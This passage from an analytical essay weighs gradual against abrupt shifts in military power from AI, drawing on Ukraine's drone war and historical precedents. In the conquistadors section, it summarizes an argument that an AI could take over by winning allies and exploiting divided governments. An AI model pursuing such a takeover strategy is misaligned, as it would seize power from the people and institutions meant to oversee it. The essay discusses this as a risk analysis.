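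Robot installations are only a rough measure of how fast a country could expand production, and Japan, South Korea and Germany could add their factories to the American side. Better designs could also make up for smaller numbers, though in Lanchester's model a country outnumbered nine to one would need weapons 81 times as good to fight on equal terms.

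## What each side concludes from the Russia–Ukraine war

The war between Russia and Ukraine is the largest test so far of drones and battlefield AI, and both sides of the argument can cite it. Both armies have changed how they fight within months, much faster than the Pentagon changes in peacetime. But each has also countered the other's inventions quickly, and the front has moved little since late 2022. The war is weak evidence about what a large lead in AI would do, because neither army has had one.

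### Drones, robots and the front in late 2026

Ukrainian officials said the country made about 2.2 million drones in 2024. It now plans to make seven million, according to the newsletter *Modern Warfare*. Many are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot wearing video goggles steers into the target.

Drones cause most of the casualties. In ChinaTalk's *Ukraine's Drone War*, Rob Lee, who studies the war at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, said he had asked more than 15 Ukrainian battalion and brigade commanders, or their intelligence officers, what share of casualties they attributed to drones. The most common answer was 80 percent, and answers ranged from 75 to 95 percent. Later estimates are higher. CSIS's *Russian Blood and Treasure* (July 2026) cites estimates of over 90 percent for Russian casualties, and The Spectator's *The drone delusion* (2026) gives 96 percent for March.

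These percentages don't show how much drones and artillery depend on each other. Shells destroy the tree lines where soldiers hide and keep infantry off open ground, which makes the soldiers easier for drones to hit. Drones find targets for the artillery. Russian troops often advance one or two at a time, and against one man a cheap drone is more efficient than a shell. Lee thinks artillery would probably be the main killer in a large conventional war involving NATO, at least at first.

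Much of what people call AI on these drones is simple. Lee said that on many FPV drones, the pilot points the camera at a target and clicks a button, and the drone more or less follows the target even if the video signal drops out. He would not call that AI. He had also been hearing for two years that swarms, groups of drones that coordinate among themselves, would arrive "this year."

More capable drones have since reached the front. CSIS describes one such drone, the Hornet, which costs roughly $6,000, flies up to 150 kilometers and comes from a partnership of Ukrainian and American companies. Its software picks out targets in live video, recognizes decoys and steers the final part of the flight without a satellite link that Russia could jam. CSIS does not estimate what share of Ukraine's strikes such drones carry out.

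Drones have not yet replaced many people. An FPV team normally has four members, and an assault by four to eight infantrymen may need support from four drone teams. Lee said drone operators outnumber infantry by two or three to one in those operations.

Ground robots are spreading fastest. Farrell (2026), in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*, reports 31,398 missions in October, compared with 7,511 in January, so the number doubled about every four and a half months. Units earn points toward equipment for each mission they log, so some of the growth may come from better record-keeping. The vast majority of missions are supply runs through areas where Russian drones destroy ordinary trucks. People still control most of these robots remotely, and Lee said the robots often lose the signal.

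The front, meanwhile, moves very slowly. The table uses CSIS's figures, which measure how far the front line shifted during each offensive.

| Offensive | Period | Average advance per day |
|---|---|---|
| Opening phases of the war | 2022 | about 3,000 to over 7,000 meters |
| Russian, toward Pokrovsk | February 2024 to January 2026 | 70 meters |
| Russian, toward Kostiantynivka | August 2025 to June 2026 | 50 meters |
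| Russian, toward Sloviansk | December 2025 to June 2026 | 90 meters |
| Ukrainian, near Oleksandrivka | January to June 2026 | 90 meters |

Russia took 0.6 percent of Ukraine's territory in 2024 and 0.8 percent in 2025, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia's Invasion of Ukraine Has Slowed to a Crawl*. In 2026 it began to lose ground in some months. The Institute for the Study of War, which maps the front daily, found that Russia had a net loss of territory in October for the second month in a row (Cole, 2026, *Map shows Russia losing ground amid heaviest casualties since start of war*).

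Analysts disagree about whether Russia gained or lost ground in November. *Putin's Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November* (Smart and Pfarrer, 2026) reports that the same institute found a net Russian gain of just under 20 square kilometers. But *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn* (Jomini of the West, 2026) counts net Russian losses in six consecutive reporting periods up to November 30. The disputed 20 square kilometers is only about one six-thousandth of the Ukrainian territory that Russia holds.

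### How much AI guidance improves a drone

The best-known numbers on battlefield AI come from Shashank Joshi, defense editor of *The Economist*. He gave them in a conversation with Horowitz on February 26, 2025, according to ChinaTalk's *Trump's Pivot to Putin*. Ukrainian pilots had told Joshi that an average pilot hit the target with perhaps 15 to 20 percent of FPV drones, while a highly trained pilot in an elite unit could reach 70 to 75 percent. With AI steering the last few hundred meters, the rate was more than 80 percent. The table shows how many drones each hit would take at these rates, and how much more a guided drone could cost before the guidance stopped saving money.

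| Pilot | Hit rate without AI | Drones per hit | Highest worthwhile price of a guided drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 15 to 20% | 5 to 7 | 4 to 5 times the ordinary price |
| Elite | 70 to 75% | about 1.4 | 1.07 to 1.14 times the ordinary price |
| Any, with AI guidance | (80% with AI) | 1.25 | |

AI guidance therefore helps an army of hurriedly trained recruits far more than an elite unit. Joshi told ChinaTalk that a new operator could reach the higher rate with about 30 minutes of training. An army that loses experienced pilots could then replace them quickly, which matters a great deal in a long war and for European armies with few reserves.

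Joshi's numbers came from conversations rather than a controlled trial. His figure for AI guidance reflected what he saw among the organizations that build such systems, which might choose easier targets or better weather than an average crew gets. A hit also may not destroy the target. One Ukrainian brigade told Lee that it had needed more than 60 FPV drones to stop two heavily armored Russian tanks, and that a gearbox failure, not a drone, had stopped the first.

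Later figures count hits, which can't be converted into a hit rate without the number of launches. Ukraine's drone branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, reported hitting 13,468 Russian soldiers in September 2026 and 20,002 in November, according to Militarnyi's *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026* (2026). The branch confirmed the strikes in the Ukrainian military's own tracking system. The increase of nearly half in two months could reflect better guidance, more drones or more Russian soldiers in the open.

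Both armies also avoid jamming without AI by flying drones that trail a thin optical fiber, which carries the pilot's commands. To find out what AI adds, an army would have to compare similar crews attacking similar targets with and without it, and repeat the comparison as the enemy adapted.

### Biddle's case that the war resembles earlier ones

In the summer of 2023, Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, wrote the best-known gradualist account of the war. In Military Times' *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (2023), he argued that the war's results were mostly familiar, even though some of the tools were new.

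Biddle compared tank losses in Ukraine with those in the two world wars, when few people thought the tank was finished. Russia and Ukraine had each lost more than half of their initial tanks in a year and a half, and many observers concluded that the tank was obsolete. Germany lost 113 percent of its starting number in 1943 and 122 percent in 1944 (losses could exceed 100 percent because factories kept building more). Britain lost 98 percent of its tanks in four days at the Battle of Amiens in 1918.

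Biddle then estimated that Ukrainian artillery was inflicting about eight casualties per hundred shells, compared with three in the Second World War and two in the First. His estimate assumed that artillery caused 85 percent of Russian casualties. He saw slow and steady growth of about 0.05 casualties per hundred shells each year.

Biddle's explanation is that armies adapt. Russia learned to jam the satellite signals that guide American HIMARS rockets, making the rockets much less accurate. Changes in behavior matter even more, because soldiers who spread out, take cover and hide are hard to kill with any weapon. According to the Hoover Institution, fewer than 200 Ukrainian soldiers now typically hold a square kilometer of active front, with 10 to 30 infantrymen on the line itself.

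The artillery comparison is now out of date. One brigade commander told Lee that artillery had caused 90 percent of casualties in the summer of 2023, so Biddle's figure of 85 percent was reasonable when he wrote. The same commander said that drones caused 80 percent two years later. By Joshi's figures, even an average FPV pilot scored 15 to 20 hits per hundred drones. If artillery improved by 0.05 casualties per hundred shells each year, it would need 140 years to go from eight to 15. The comparison is rough, because a hit on an empty vehicle causes no casualties and other guided weapons were already accurate, but the drone figures look more like a break in the trend than a continuation of it.

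Biddle's argument about results has held up better. CSIS, which has no stake in his theory, compared the biggest recent offensives with those in earlier wars and found them about as slow as the Battle of the Somme in 1916, even though the attacking army now has millions of drones instead of horses and unguided shells.

However, the front could also be slow because drones greatly strengthened the defender, so its slowness does not prove that the new weapons had little effect. Trench warfare in 1916 was static partly because machine guns and artillery had changed war so much. CSIS attributes the slow advances in Ukraine to minefields, fortifications and shelling as well as drones, which make movement dangerous across a zone 20 to 40 kilometers wide.

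Biddle also replies, as quoted in Hungarian Conservative's *How the Lessons of the War in Ukraine Are Reshaping Future Battlefields*, that the war had produced both breakthroughs and stalemates with the same new weapons, so the weapons could not explain the difference. Columbia's Saltzman Institute summarizes his thesis as the claim that how forces use technology often matters more than changes in the technology. The mix of breakthroughs and stalemates was strong evidence for this in 2023, but it is weaker now because the major advances all came in 2022, before either army had FPV drones in large numbers.

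Biddle also has historical evidence for his view. The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* reports that in 2004 he listed six inventions, including dynamite, the machine gun and the airplane, that military thinkers at first expected to change war more than they did. But a list of overestimates cannot show how often people underestimated new inventions.

### The race between drones and countermeasures

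Russia's jet-powered attack drones, which are faster and harder to shoot down than the older propeller models, are a recent example of the cycle that Biddle described. Ukraine's prime minister warned that their use was rising sharply (Myronyshena 2026, *Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in November*). By December 6 Ukraine was shooting down 80 percent of them, according to its commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi (Fenbert 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*).

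Drapatyi still called the remaining 20 percent "a bloody awful situation." If Russia did launch 6,500 in a month and Ukraine stopped 80 percent, 1,300 would get through. So even a countermeasure that comes quickly can leave the attacker with a useful weapon.

Some countermeasures are almost free. Ukraine hangs netting over its supply roads, and Russia keeps its tanks farther from the front at night, when Ukrainian bombers hunt them. Russia has also organized a specialized drone warfare unit, Rubikon, which has been effective at striking Ukrainian drone operators, whom better drone guidance does not protect.

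### The case that armies can change quickly

The same record undermines another common gradualist argument, that armed forces need many years to reorganize around a new technology. In Ukraine, drones replaced artillery as the main cause of casualties in about two years. Nearly every Ukrainian brigade now has a company or battalion for ground robots, which were experimental a year or so earlier. In October 2026, Ukrainian forces used a large drone to carry a wounded soldier from the front for the first time, and by early December they had made ten such flights.

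Most of those who see a revolution in the war are defense analysts, not AI-risk researchers. A 2026 paper from the Carnegie Endowment argues that several trends in Ukraine together meet the test for a "revolution in military affairs," the strategists' term for a structural change in how wars are fought. In *Ukraine's Drone War*, from the Hudson Institute, Can Kasapoglu makes a related argument. He credits Ukraine's success to expendable designs, fast cycles of adaptation and high output, but warns that Ukraine depends on Chinese parts.

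Western forces have been slower to learn from the war. *How to Lose the Drone War*, an article in Foreign Affairs, finds that the United States "has largely missed this revolution" and still relies mainly on larger, more expensive drones from a decade ago. The Carnegie paper cites the head of the German arms maker Rheinmetall, who spoke dismissively of Ukraine's drones in March 2026. Terajima (2026) reports in *Ukrainian troops share battlefield drone expertise with 4 NATO allies* that in November, during an American-led exercise, Ukrainian soldiers taught allied troops to use small drones.

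In The Cipher Brief's *What's Holding Back America's Drone Revolution?* (2026), retired vice admiral Frank Whitworth blames tradition, popular culture and the emotions of military leaders for America's slow shift to uncrewed warfare. If he is right, much of the delay comes from attitudes, which fear of losing a war can change quickly.

This contrast supports the gradualists' view of peacetime and their opponents' view of war. Armies adopt what works quickly when they may be destroyed next month, but take years when they feel safe. A military that saw AGI as an emergency might therefore adapt much faster than the Pentagon's record suggests. But its rival would be frightened too, and in Ukraine, where both armies adapted fast, much of the benefit canceled out.

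The largest recent change is in losses, not territory. CSIS estimates that Russia suffered two to three casualties for each Ukrainian casualty during much of the war, but nearly eight in the first half of 2026, in large part because of Ukraine's drones, including those with AI. Drapatyi said on December 6 that monthly Ukrainian losses had fallen by 25 percent in four months, even though his forces were attacking on two fronts (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine's military losses fell by 25% over past 4 months*). He has also reformed the army's command and avoids sacrificing soldiers for single positions, so technology explains only part of the decline.

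A front can stay still for years while one army wears out, and then move suddenly, as the Western Front did in 1918. CSIS estimates that Russia was losing 30,000 to 34,000 soldiers a month in 2026 and recruiting about 27,000. Joshi warned in the 2025 conversation that wars are "non-linear" and that the outcome also depends on politics and the economy. If Russia's army did collapse, a technology that had spread gradually would have helped cause an abrupt change in power. That would still differ from the abrupt-shift view, in which the speed comes from the AI itself.

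### Precise mass

Horowitz's idea of *precise mass* doesn't fit neatly with either side's reading of the war. For decades, only rich countries could hit distant targets accurately, and they could afford relatively few of the missiles needed. Better AI, cheaper manufacturing and the spread of basic guidance technology now let almost anyone strike accurately and in large numbers. In CFR's *Autonomous Ukraine*, Horowitz says this is "fundamentally transforming" how countries fight.

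Horowitz therefore rejects Biddle's conclusion that the change is merely incremental. But precise mass is hard to monopolize because its ingredients are cheap and widely available. Horowitz's theory of adoption predicts that such an innovation will spread fast and that nobody will keep a lead in it for long. Russia, Ukraine and Iran all have precise mass.

*Drones and the Changing Character of War*, an article from the US Army War College, describes how cheap, accurate weapons force troops to scatter, gather briefly to take an objective, and scatter again. It also cites the "Red Queen effect," in which rivals must keep improving just to hold their relative positions.

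Precise mass doesn't require very advanced AI either. Horowitz said that one person might someday oversee 50 weapons that each fly the last two kilometers on their own, and that commanders might not want those weapons to communicate, because an enemy could jam or hack the signals. Joshi said in the later ChinaTalk conversation that once a drone has long range, a large warhead and protection against jamming and bad weather, it is a cruise missile, though perhaps a cheaper one. Radio physics and cost explain some of the limits that seem to come from inadequate AI.

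Someone who expects an abrupt shift can agree with all of this but deny that it applies to superintelligence. FPV drones spread because anyone could buy the parts. The first superintelligence might run only in a few guarded data centers, and its inventions might be hard to copy from wreckage.

### What a stalemate between equals can show

Ukraine and Russia have had similar technology for most of the war, and evenly matched armies tend to reach a stalemate whether or not a large lead in AI would be decisive. If a stalemate was equally likely either way, someone who thought there was a 30 percent chance that such a lead would be decisive should not change that estimate because of the stalemate.

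This also limits Weisiger's use of the war to show that every innovation draws a counter. The war is good evidence of that for two opponents who employ similar engineers and can capture and examine each other's equipment, but it cannot show how long a counter would take against an opponent whose designs nobody on the other side understood. For the same reason, the failure of Russia's cyber attacks to stop Ukraine's army is limited evidence.

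The armies have not been equal everywhere, and the exceptions are more informative than the overall stalemate. When Ukraine invaded Russia's Kursk region in August 2024, the Russian forces there had few drones and many poorly trained conscripts. Lee called the invasion the last real breakthrough. It suggests that armies can advance again where the other side lacks drones, but Ukraine also had the advantage of surprise, and Russia recaptured most of the ground within eight months.

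The first half of 2026 is another partial test of how much a modest technological lead matters. Ukraine's medium-range drones improved, and SpaceX limited Russia's access to its Starlink satellite network, which probably made it harder for Russian commanders to control their units. Ukraine gained a large advantage in casualties but still advanced only 90 meters a day in its most significant counterattack. Its technological lead seems to have affected casualties much more than territory.

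Ukraine also has indirect access to some of the world's best military AI. Joshi said that American commands had spent three years helping Ukraine combine satellite and radar images, intercepted phone records and other data into a single picture of the war. That help did not bring victory, but the United States limited what it would share, and Ukraine lacked the aircraft and missiles to act on everything it could see.

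Other features of the war may not carry over to a contest between the United States and China. Neither army has won control of the air, and one that did might be able to bomb drone crews and supply depots freely. An article in War on the Rocks cites the historian Jeremy Black's remark that the age of cavalry was really an age of bad infantry. Drones may likewise dominate in Ukraine partly because both armies lack effective air power and trained infantry. This weakens both predictions of a drone revolution elsewhere and the claim that wars between great powers will be static.

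### Observations that would separate the two views

It would be more useful to measure how long each advantage lasts than how far the front moves. Analysts could record when a new drone or program first appears, how much it raises hit rates, and when the enemy brings those rates back down. If better AI shortens this cycle for both armies, they will fight a faster version of the same war, as gradualists expect. If one army introduces improvements faster than the other can counter them, its advantages will add up. Software updates are the best place to look for this, because they can reach thousands of drones in a day without new production.

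The number of people needed for each drone is another good indicator. A crew of four now launches one FPV drone at a time. If one operator could reliably direct 50 drones despite jamming, a country with better AI could make up for having a much smaller army. If crews stayed about the same size while the software improved, the limit would be launching, repairing and resupplying drones.

The best test of whether a lead in AI can produce breakthroughs as well as better casualty ratios would be a war in which one army's AI was a year or two ahead but both armies had similar numbers of soldiers, shells and drones. The 1991 Gulf War had a large technological gap, but the two sides differed in so many other ways that analysts cannot isolate the effect of any one technology. If the army with better AI repeatedly broke through prepared defenses before the other could adapt, gradualists would have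 to give up a central part of their case. If it killed more of the enemy but still advanced at walking pace or slower, gradualists would have evidence that their view also applies when one side has better AI.

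## Comparisons with the atomic bomb, electricity and the conquistadors

Neither army in Ukraine has had a large lead in AI, so people who want to know what such a lead would do often turn to older cases. Those who expect an abrupt shift cite the atomic bomb, the Spanish conquest of Mexico and the 1991 Gulf War, while gradualists usually cite electricity. Historians disagree about why some of these events turned out as they did. Even where the history is clear, it applies to AI only if AI resembles the older case in the ways that mattered, and the two sides usually disagree about whether it does.

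### The atomic bomb

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner writes that superintelligence will let those who have it dominate those who do not, to a degree "unseen since the advent of the atomic era." Jordan Schneider said on ChinaTalk that business leaders such as Dario Amodei and Alex Wang compare AGI to the Manhattan Project because, in their account, war would never be the same once one country succeeded.

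The atomic bomb changed war suddenly. In March 1945 the United States sent about 300 bombers to burn down much of Tokyo. Five months later a single aircraft destroyed most of Hiroshima. The Manhattan Project had taken about three years, and nearly everyone outside it was unaware of the work, although Soviet spies had infiltrated it.

The arsenal grew much more slowly. The United States had two atomic bombs at the end of 1945, nine a year later, 13 at the end of 1947 and 50 at the end of 1948. In May 1949 the Harmon report, an official American study, considered an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but would not by itself force a surrender or keep the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe.

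The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years and brought little political control. In that time the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy and blockaded West Berlin. In August 1949 it tested its own bomb, a close copy of an American design that its spies had stolen. A month earlier, the CIA had estimated that the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb in 1953.

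This record is evidence against the idea that a monopoly on a revolutionary weapon automatically lets a country dictate terms. It is weaker evidence about what a country could do if it tried, because the United States never threatened to destroy the Soviet Union with atomic bombs if it refused to give way. A more ruthless government, or one with 500 bombs instead of 50, might have gained more.

Aschenbrenner also cites the bomb as a model for how the leading country should use its advantage. The United States offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology if they gave up nuclear weapons. But the treaty that established this bargain dates from 1968, when five countries already had the bomb, so the American lead did not produce the treaty quickly.

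Danzig drew a different lesson from the bomb in his interview with ChinaTalk. After it appeared, some people thought the United States no longer needed strong conventional forces. They found it still needed them for smaller conflicts, where nuclear weapons were no use. Danzig thinks officials who wait for AGI are making the same mistake.

AI differs from the atomic bomb in ways that support both sides of the disagreement. An atomic bomb could not design a better one, so the American lead did not widen by itself, as a lead in AI might. The scarcity of plutonium and enriched uranium also kept the early arsenal small, whereas a company can copy a trained AI onto as many suitable computers as it has. However, factories would still have to build the weapons that the AI designed. The explosion over Hiroshima also proved to every government that the bomb worked, but governments could disagree for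 years about what a rival's AI can do.

Horowitz rejects the comparison altogether. When Schneider asked what test result would persuade him that AI was the next stealth bomber or nuclear weapon, Horowitz said that was "the wrong way to think about it," because AI is not "a specific widget."

### Electricity

Horowitz prefers to compare AI with electricity or the combustion engine. Such technologies strengthen a country directly, by letting its armed forces do new things, and indirectly, by making it richer and better able to pay for those forces.

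*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) contains the most thorough version of this argument. Allan Dafoe directed a research center on AI governance, so the case for gradual change came partly from someone who worked on AI risk. Ding and Dafoe argue that a general-purpose technology transforms armed forces by having many military uses instead of one and by raising the output of the whole economy, and that its largest effects come late.

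Their explanation for the delay starts with factories. Replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor saved little energy. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and reorganized production around these motors. The first industrial dynamos date from the 1870s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the power in American factories. By 1919 they supplied 55 percent, and the full effect on productivity came in the 1920s.

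Ding and Dafoe find similar delays in armed forces. The table shows three of their examples.

| Use of electricity | First introduced | Widespread | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio in the British navy | 1900 | 1914 | 14 years |
| Radio in military aircraft | 1916 to 1918 | 1938 (Germany) | about 20 years |
| Electric firing of guns in the British navy | early 1870s | 1914 (half the battle fleet) | about 40 years |

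Some of the delay came from resistance within organizations rather than from engineering problems. The US Navy could have used radio in 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority. Captains were used to making their own decisions at sea, and radio let officials on land give them orders.

Countries also differed in how much they gained from electricity. Before the First World War, the Russian military worked hard to adopt it, and in 1904 it pioneered radio jamming. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and too few trained people. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of Russia's two main armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans could read detailed Russian marching orders, and they captured about 100,000 men.

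Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines to check whether Russia was backward in everything. Russia's best submarines were as good as foreign ones, although its shipbuilding industry was weak too. Ding and Dafoe conclude that a military needs a strong civilian industry to benefit from a general-purpose technology, but can master a single weapon without one.

This conclusion conflicts with another gradualist argument. Horowitz suggested in 2018 that if companies drive progress in AI, the technology may spread quickly between armed forces and narrow the gaps between them. Ding and Dafoe expect the gaps to last, because a country can buy a dynamo without having an electrical industry. If they are right, the change will be slow, but the country with the broadest base of AI engineers could stay ahead for a long time.

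The case study has some weaknesses. It covers only one technology, as Ding and Dafoe acknowledge, and the length of the delay depends on what one counts. They treat the electrically powered machine gun of the 1950s as the army's version of electric firing, which gives a delay of about 80 years, even though no army spent that whole time trying to electrify its rifles. A technology can also matter before it is widespread. According to one assessment they quote, radio intelligence was the most important single factor in defeating German submarines in the First World War, when radio use was still patchy.

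Forecasts from the period give reason to doubt predictions of a particular wonder weapon. In the 1890s, Richard Gatling, the inventor of the Gatling gun, imagined an electrical machine that could kill whole armies at the flip of a switch. In the 1930s, the British Air Ministry asked the physicist Robert Watson-Watt to look into rumors of a German death ray. He thought such a weapon unlikely and proposed using radio waves to detect aircraft instead, which led to British radar. Experts also underestimated useful technology. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who had championed electricity for two decades, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever."

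Ding and Dafoe date the current wave of AI from the early 2010s. They write that if AI followed electricity's schedule, its most important military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. They add that some evidence suggests general-purpose technologies now raise productivity sooner than they used to. A delay half as long would end in the early 2030s, about when IST's respondents expected AGI.

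The main objection to the comparison with electricity is that AGI could do much of the work of its own adoption, including at the Pentagon. Factories and navies adopting electricity had to wait for related inventions such as the steam turbine, for trained engineers, for owners to replace buildings and equipment, and for officers to accept a loss of authority. AGI could supply inventions and expertise quickly, and old equipment may matter less because much of AI runs on existing computers and networks. Reluctant officers could still cause delays.

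Ding and Dafoe themselves note that autonomy sets some AI systems apart from electricity. The comparison therefore seems a good guide only when people do most of the work of installing and directing the AI.

### The conquistadors

Daniel Kokotajlo offered a very different precedent in 2020, before he worked on *AI 2027*. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he disputed the view that an AI could take over the world only if it became stronger than everyone else combined. He pointed to three small expeditions that defeated much larger opponents. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 Spaniards, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell in 1521. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with fewer than 200 men. Between 1506 and 1513, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque seized important ports around the Indian Ocean.

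Kokotajlo argues that the conquistadors had better technology and tactics than their opponents, but nothing close to a superweapon. They won by gathering allies, and each victory persuaded more people to join them for the next battle. Kokotajlo calls a military takeover "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you." His argument is about an AI seizing power, but it could also apply to a country whose AI gave it somewhat better weapons and much better diplomacy.

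Historians agree with him about the importance of allies, and some go further. An article on Oxford University Press's blog puts Spaniards at less than 1 percent of the force that besieged Tenochtitlan. Another Oxford University Press article (2021) describes tens of thousands of Mesoamericans who served as guides, warriors and translators. According to HistoryNet's review of his work, the historian Matthew Restall considers Cortés a mediocre captain who survived a civil war among indigenous peoples that he had partly caused. The Tlaxcalans, who supplied many of the soldiers, were old enemies of the Aztecs. On this reading, the conquest was largely the Tlaxcalans' war, but a small group of foreigners received the credit and most of the long-term benefit.

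The Spanish advantage may not have been modest. Townsend (2003), in *Burying the White Gods*, treats technology as central to the conquest, including ships, horses, steel and printing as well as guns. The Spaniards were nearly invincible on open ground, and in one campaign they fought for several weeks before the first of them died. Their allies mattered enormously, but Townsend thinks Spanish technology was the reason those allies stayed. The Tlaxcalans made peace after Cortés burned more than ten of their villages, and they understood that more ships could come from across the sea.

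Townsend concludes that Cortés or some later expedition was bound to win. If so, the conquest mainly shows what a very large technological lead can do. Townsend attributes that lead to Eurasia's head start of millennia in farming, whereas an AI leader would be months or years ahead.

After Kokotajlo's talk, someone raised a similar objection, suggesting that armor the Aztecs could not pierce was in a sense a godlike power. He replied that many Spaniards exchanged their metal armor for Aztec cloth armor, which was more comfortable and almost as good, and that the Aztecs nearly wiped out the Spaniards several times. Townsend agrees that the Aztecs came close. When they drove the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan in 1520, they killed 400 to 600 of them on the causeways.

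Unlike Townsend, Sharman argues in *Myths of military revolution* that European military innovations were insignificant in overseas expansion before the Industrial Revolution. In Sharman's account, Europeans expanded by winning local support and, above all, by deferring to powerful non-Western states. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, a review essay, likewise describes recent historians who reject popular explanations based on technology and disease. Drawing a lesson for AI from the conquest of Mexico therefore requires taking a side in an unsettled debate among historians.

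#### Whether disease decided the outcome

Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed a large part of the population, including the emperor who succeeded Moctezuma. Critics on the forum where Kokotajlo posted his argument said the epidemic explained the conquest more than skill or technology did. If they are right, the conquest is a precedent only for cases where the victim is already collapsing.

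In *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, Kokotajlo wrote down forecasts before reading a 1,400-page history of the conquests, then scored them. He was 80 percent confident that he would end up giving Cortés more than a one-in-ten chance of winning without disease, and he did. He expected the Aztecs to be poorly informed about Cortés, but their intelligence was better than he had thought. He also came to see horses, rather than steel armor, as the most important Spanish technology.

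He published his forecasts first, which is good practice, but he scored them against William Prescott's 19th-century book. One critic told him that historians now had much better documents and recommended Restall and Sharman. The choice of book may have affected his answer about disease, which he based partly on the claim that Cortés had ruled all of Mexico for several months before the disease arrived. Townsend argues that this rule was probably a fiction. Cortés needed to tell the Spanish king that Moctezuma had submitted voluntarily, because the king could lawfully annex only lands that joined him freely or that he won in a just war. Townsend thinks Cortés seized Moctezuma only in April 1520, when a rival Spanish army had landed and Cortés had nothing left to lose.

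Townsend nevertheless doubts that disease decided the outcome, since it weakened Cortés's allies as well as his enemies. Kokotajlo makes the same point.

Kokotajlo's third case, the Portuguese in the Indian Ocean, tests his argument where disease did not help the invaders. The Portuguese took ports and sea routes there, but no large inland empire. StrategyPage's *Challenging the Idea of European Military Prowess in the Age of Expansion*, a review of a book by Sharman, reports that from about 1500 to 1800 Europeans created notable land empires only in the Americas, where disease was more decisive than military superiority. In Africa and Asia they held mostly small coastal footholds. This pattern is the best evidence against Kokotajlo's argument. A modest advantage in weapons and cunning could win a foothold almost anywhere, but it seems to have won empires only where disease was killing the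 population.

#### How complete the conquest was

Other replies questioned whether "conquest" is the right word. The Spaniards at first ruled through local nobles and kept the existing tribute system. They took far longer to subdue the Maya, who had no single emperor to capture. According to one commenter, the last native rebellion in Mexico ended only in 1933.

Kokotajlo answered that the test should be when the losing side no longer had a realistic chance to expel the invaders, rather than when the invaders gained full control, even if the worst consequences came generations later. This is a reasonable test for AI too, because a country could lose its ability to resist a rival years before the rival controlled anything inside its borders.

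Modern states would be harder to surprise than the Aztecs or the Incas. Pizarro questioned Cortés about Mexico before sailing to Peru, while the Incas had never heard of the conquest there. Today's governments have read about AI for years and watch each other's laboratories. The Aztecs also had no way to strike back at Spain, whereas a nuclear power could retaliate against an attacker. But a superintelligence might understand its opponents much better than they understand it, and it could look for divided governments and resentful allies, as Cortés did.

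### The 1991 Gulf War

Aschenbrenner's favorite example of a technological lead is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, roughly as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, and months to prepare its defenses. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. According to *Situational Awareness*, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as guided weapons, stealth and tank sights.

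He argues that if superintelligence compressed a century of military progress into ten years, a lead of two or three years would equal the coalition's lead over Iraq.

The conversion equates inventing weapons with having them. By 1991 the coalition had built its weapons in quantity and had trained crews to use them for years. It also bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks before the ground war began.

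Stephen Biddle, whose account of Ukraine stresses how armies adapt, offered a rival explanation of the Gulf War in his 1996 article *Victory Misunderstood*, arguing that technology was so effective because the Iraqis made serious mistakes. At the Battle of 73 Easting, American tanks with thermal sights found an Iraqi Republican Guard force in a sandstorm and destroyed much of it with very few losses. The Iraqis had piled sand around their vehicles instead of digging them into the ground. The piles did not stop American shells and made the vehicles easier to spot. Iraqi lookouts also failed to give warning.

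Biddle used computer simulations of the battle to separate the two causes. American losses rose sharply when he removed the advanced American technology, and also when he kept it but corrected the Iraqi mistakes. Some US Marines fought in much older tanks and also lost very few people, which is hard to explain by technology alone. In Biddle's view, mistakes do more damage when the enemy has better technology. Against a skilled opponent, the same coalition would probably still have won, but with much heavier losses.

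Gradualists can conclude that a technological lead would count for less against a competent army. China's forces are far better equipped than Iraq's were, but they have so little recent combat experience that nobody knows how many mistakes they would make.

Biddle's explanation may also be less reassuring than it sounds. In 1991 an army could buy technology without having the skill to use it, but AI could supply both. A superintelligence might notice every badly placed tank and exploit mistakes too small for a human commander to see. On the other hand, a weaker AI could have advised the Iraqi defenders to dig in. If most of the benefit comes from avoiding obvious mistakes, an army with merely good AI could get much of it.

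The war also had limited political results. Saddam Hussein remained in power for 12 more years, partly because the coalition chose to stop after freeing Kuwait.

### What each comparison assumes about AI

People usually start with a view of AI and choose the case that fits it, rather than forming their view by studying the cases. The table lists what has to be true of AI for each comparison to be a good guide.

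| Comparison | How fast power changed | What it assumes about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Overnight in 1945, though a large arsenal took years | One project can produce a capability that is decisive by itself |
| Electricity | Over about 40 years | People have to find each use and reorganize around it |
| Conquistadors | Within two to seven years | Somewhat better weapons and strategy are enough to turn opponents against each other |
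| Gulf War | In 100 hours, after weeks of bombing | The leader can field its new weapons before the rival catches up |

In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), the political scientist Jon Lindsay, a gradualist, puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero, because he thinks machines cannot supply the judgment and commitment that war requires. He expects the future of military automation to be "as long and complicated as its history." That expectation follows naturally if AI will always be a tool. Aschenbrenner assumes there will be a billion superintelligent scientists, so he sees little relevance in the slow spread of earlier tools.

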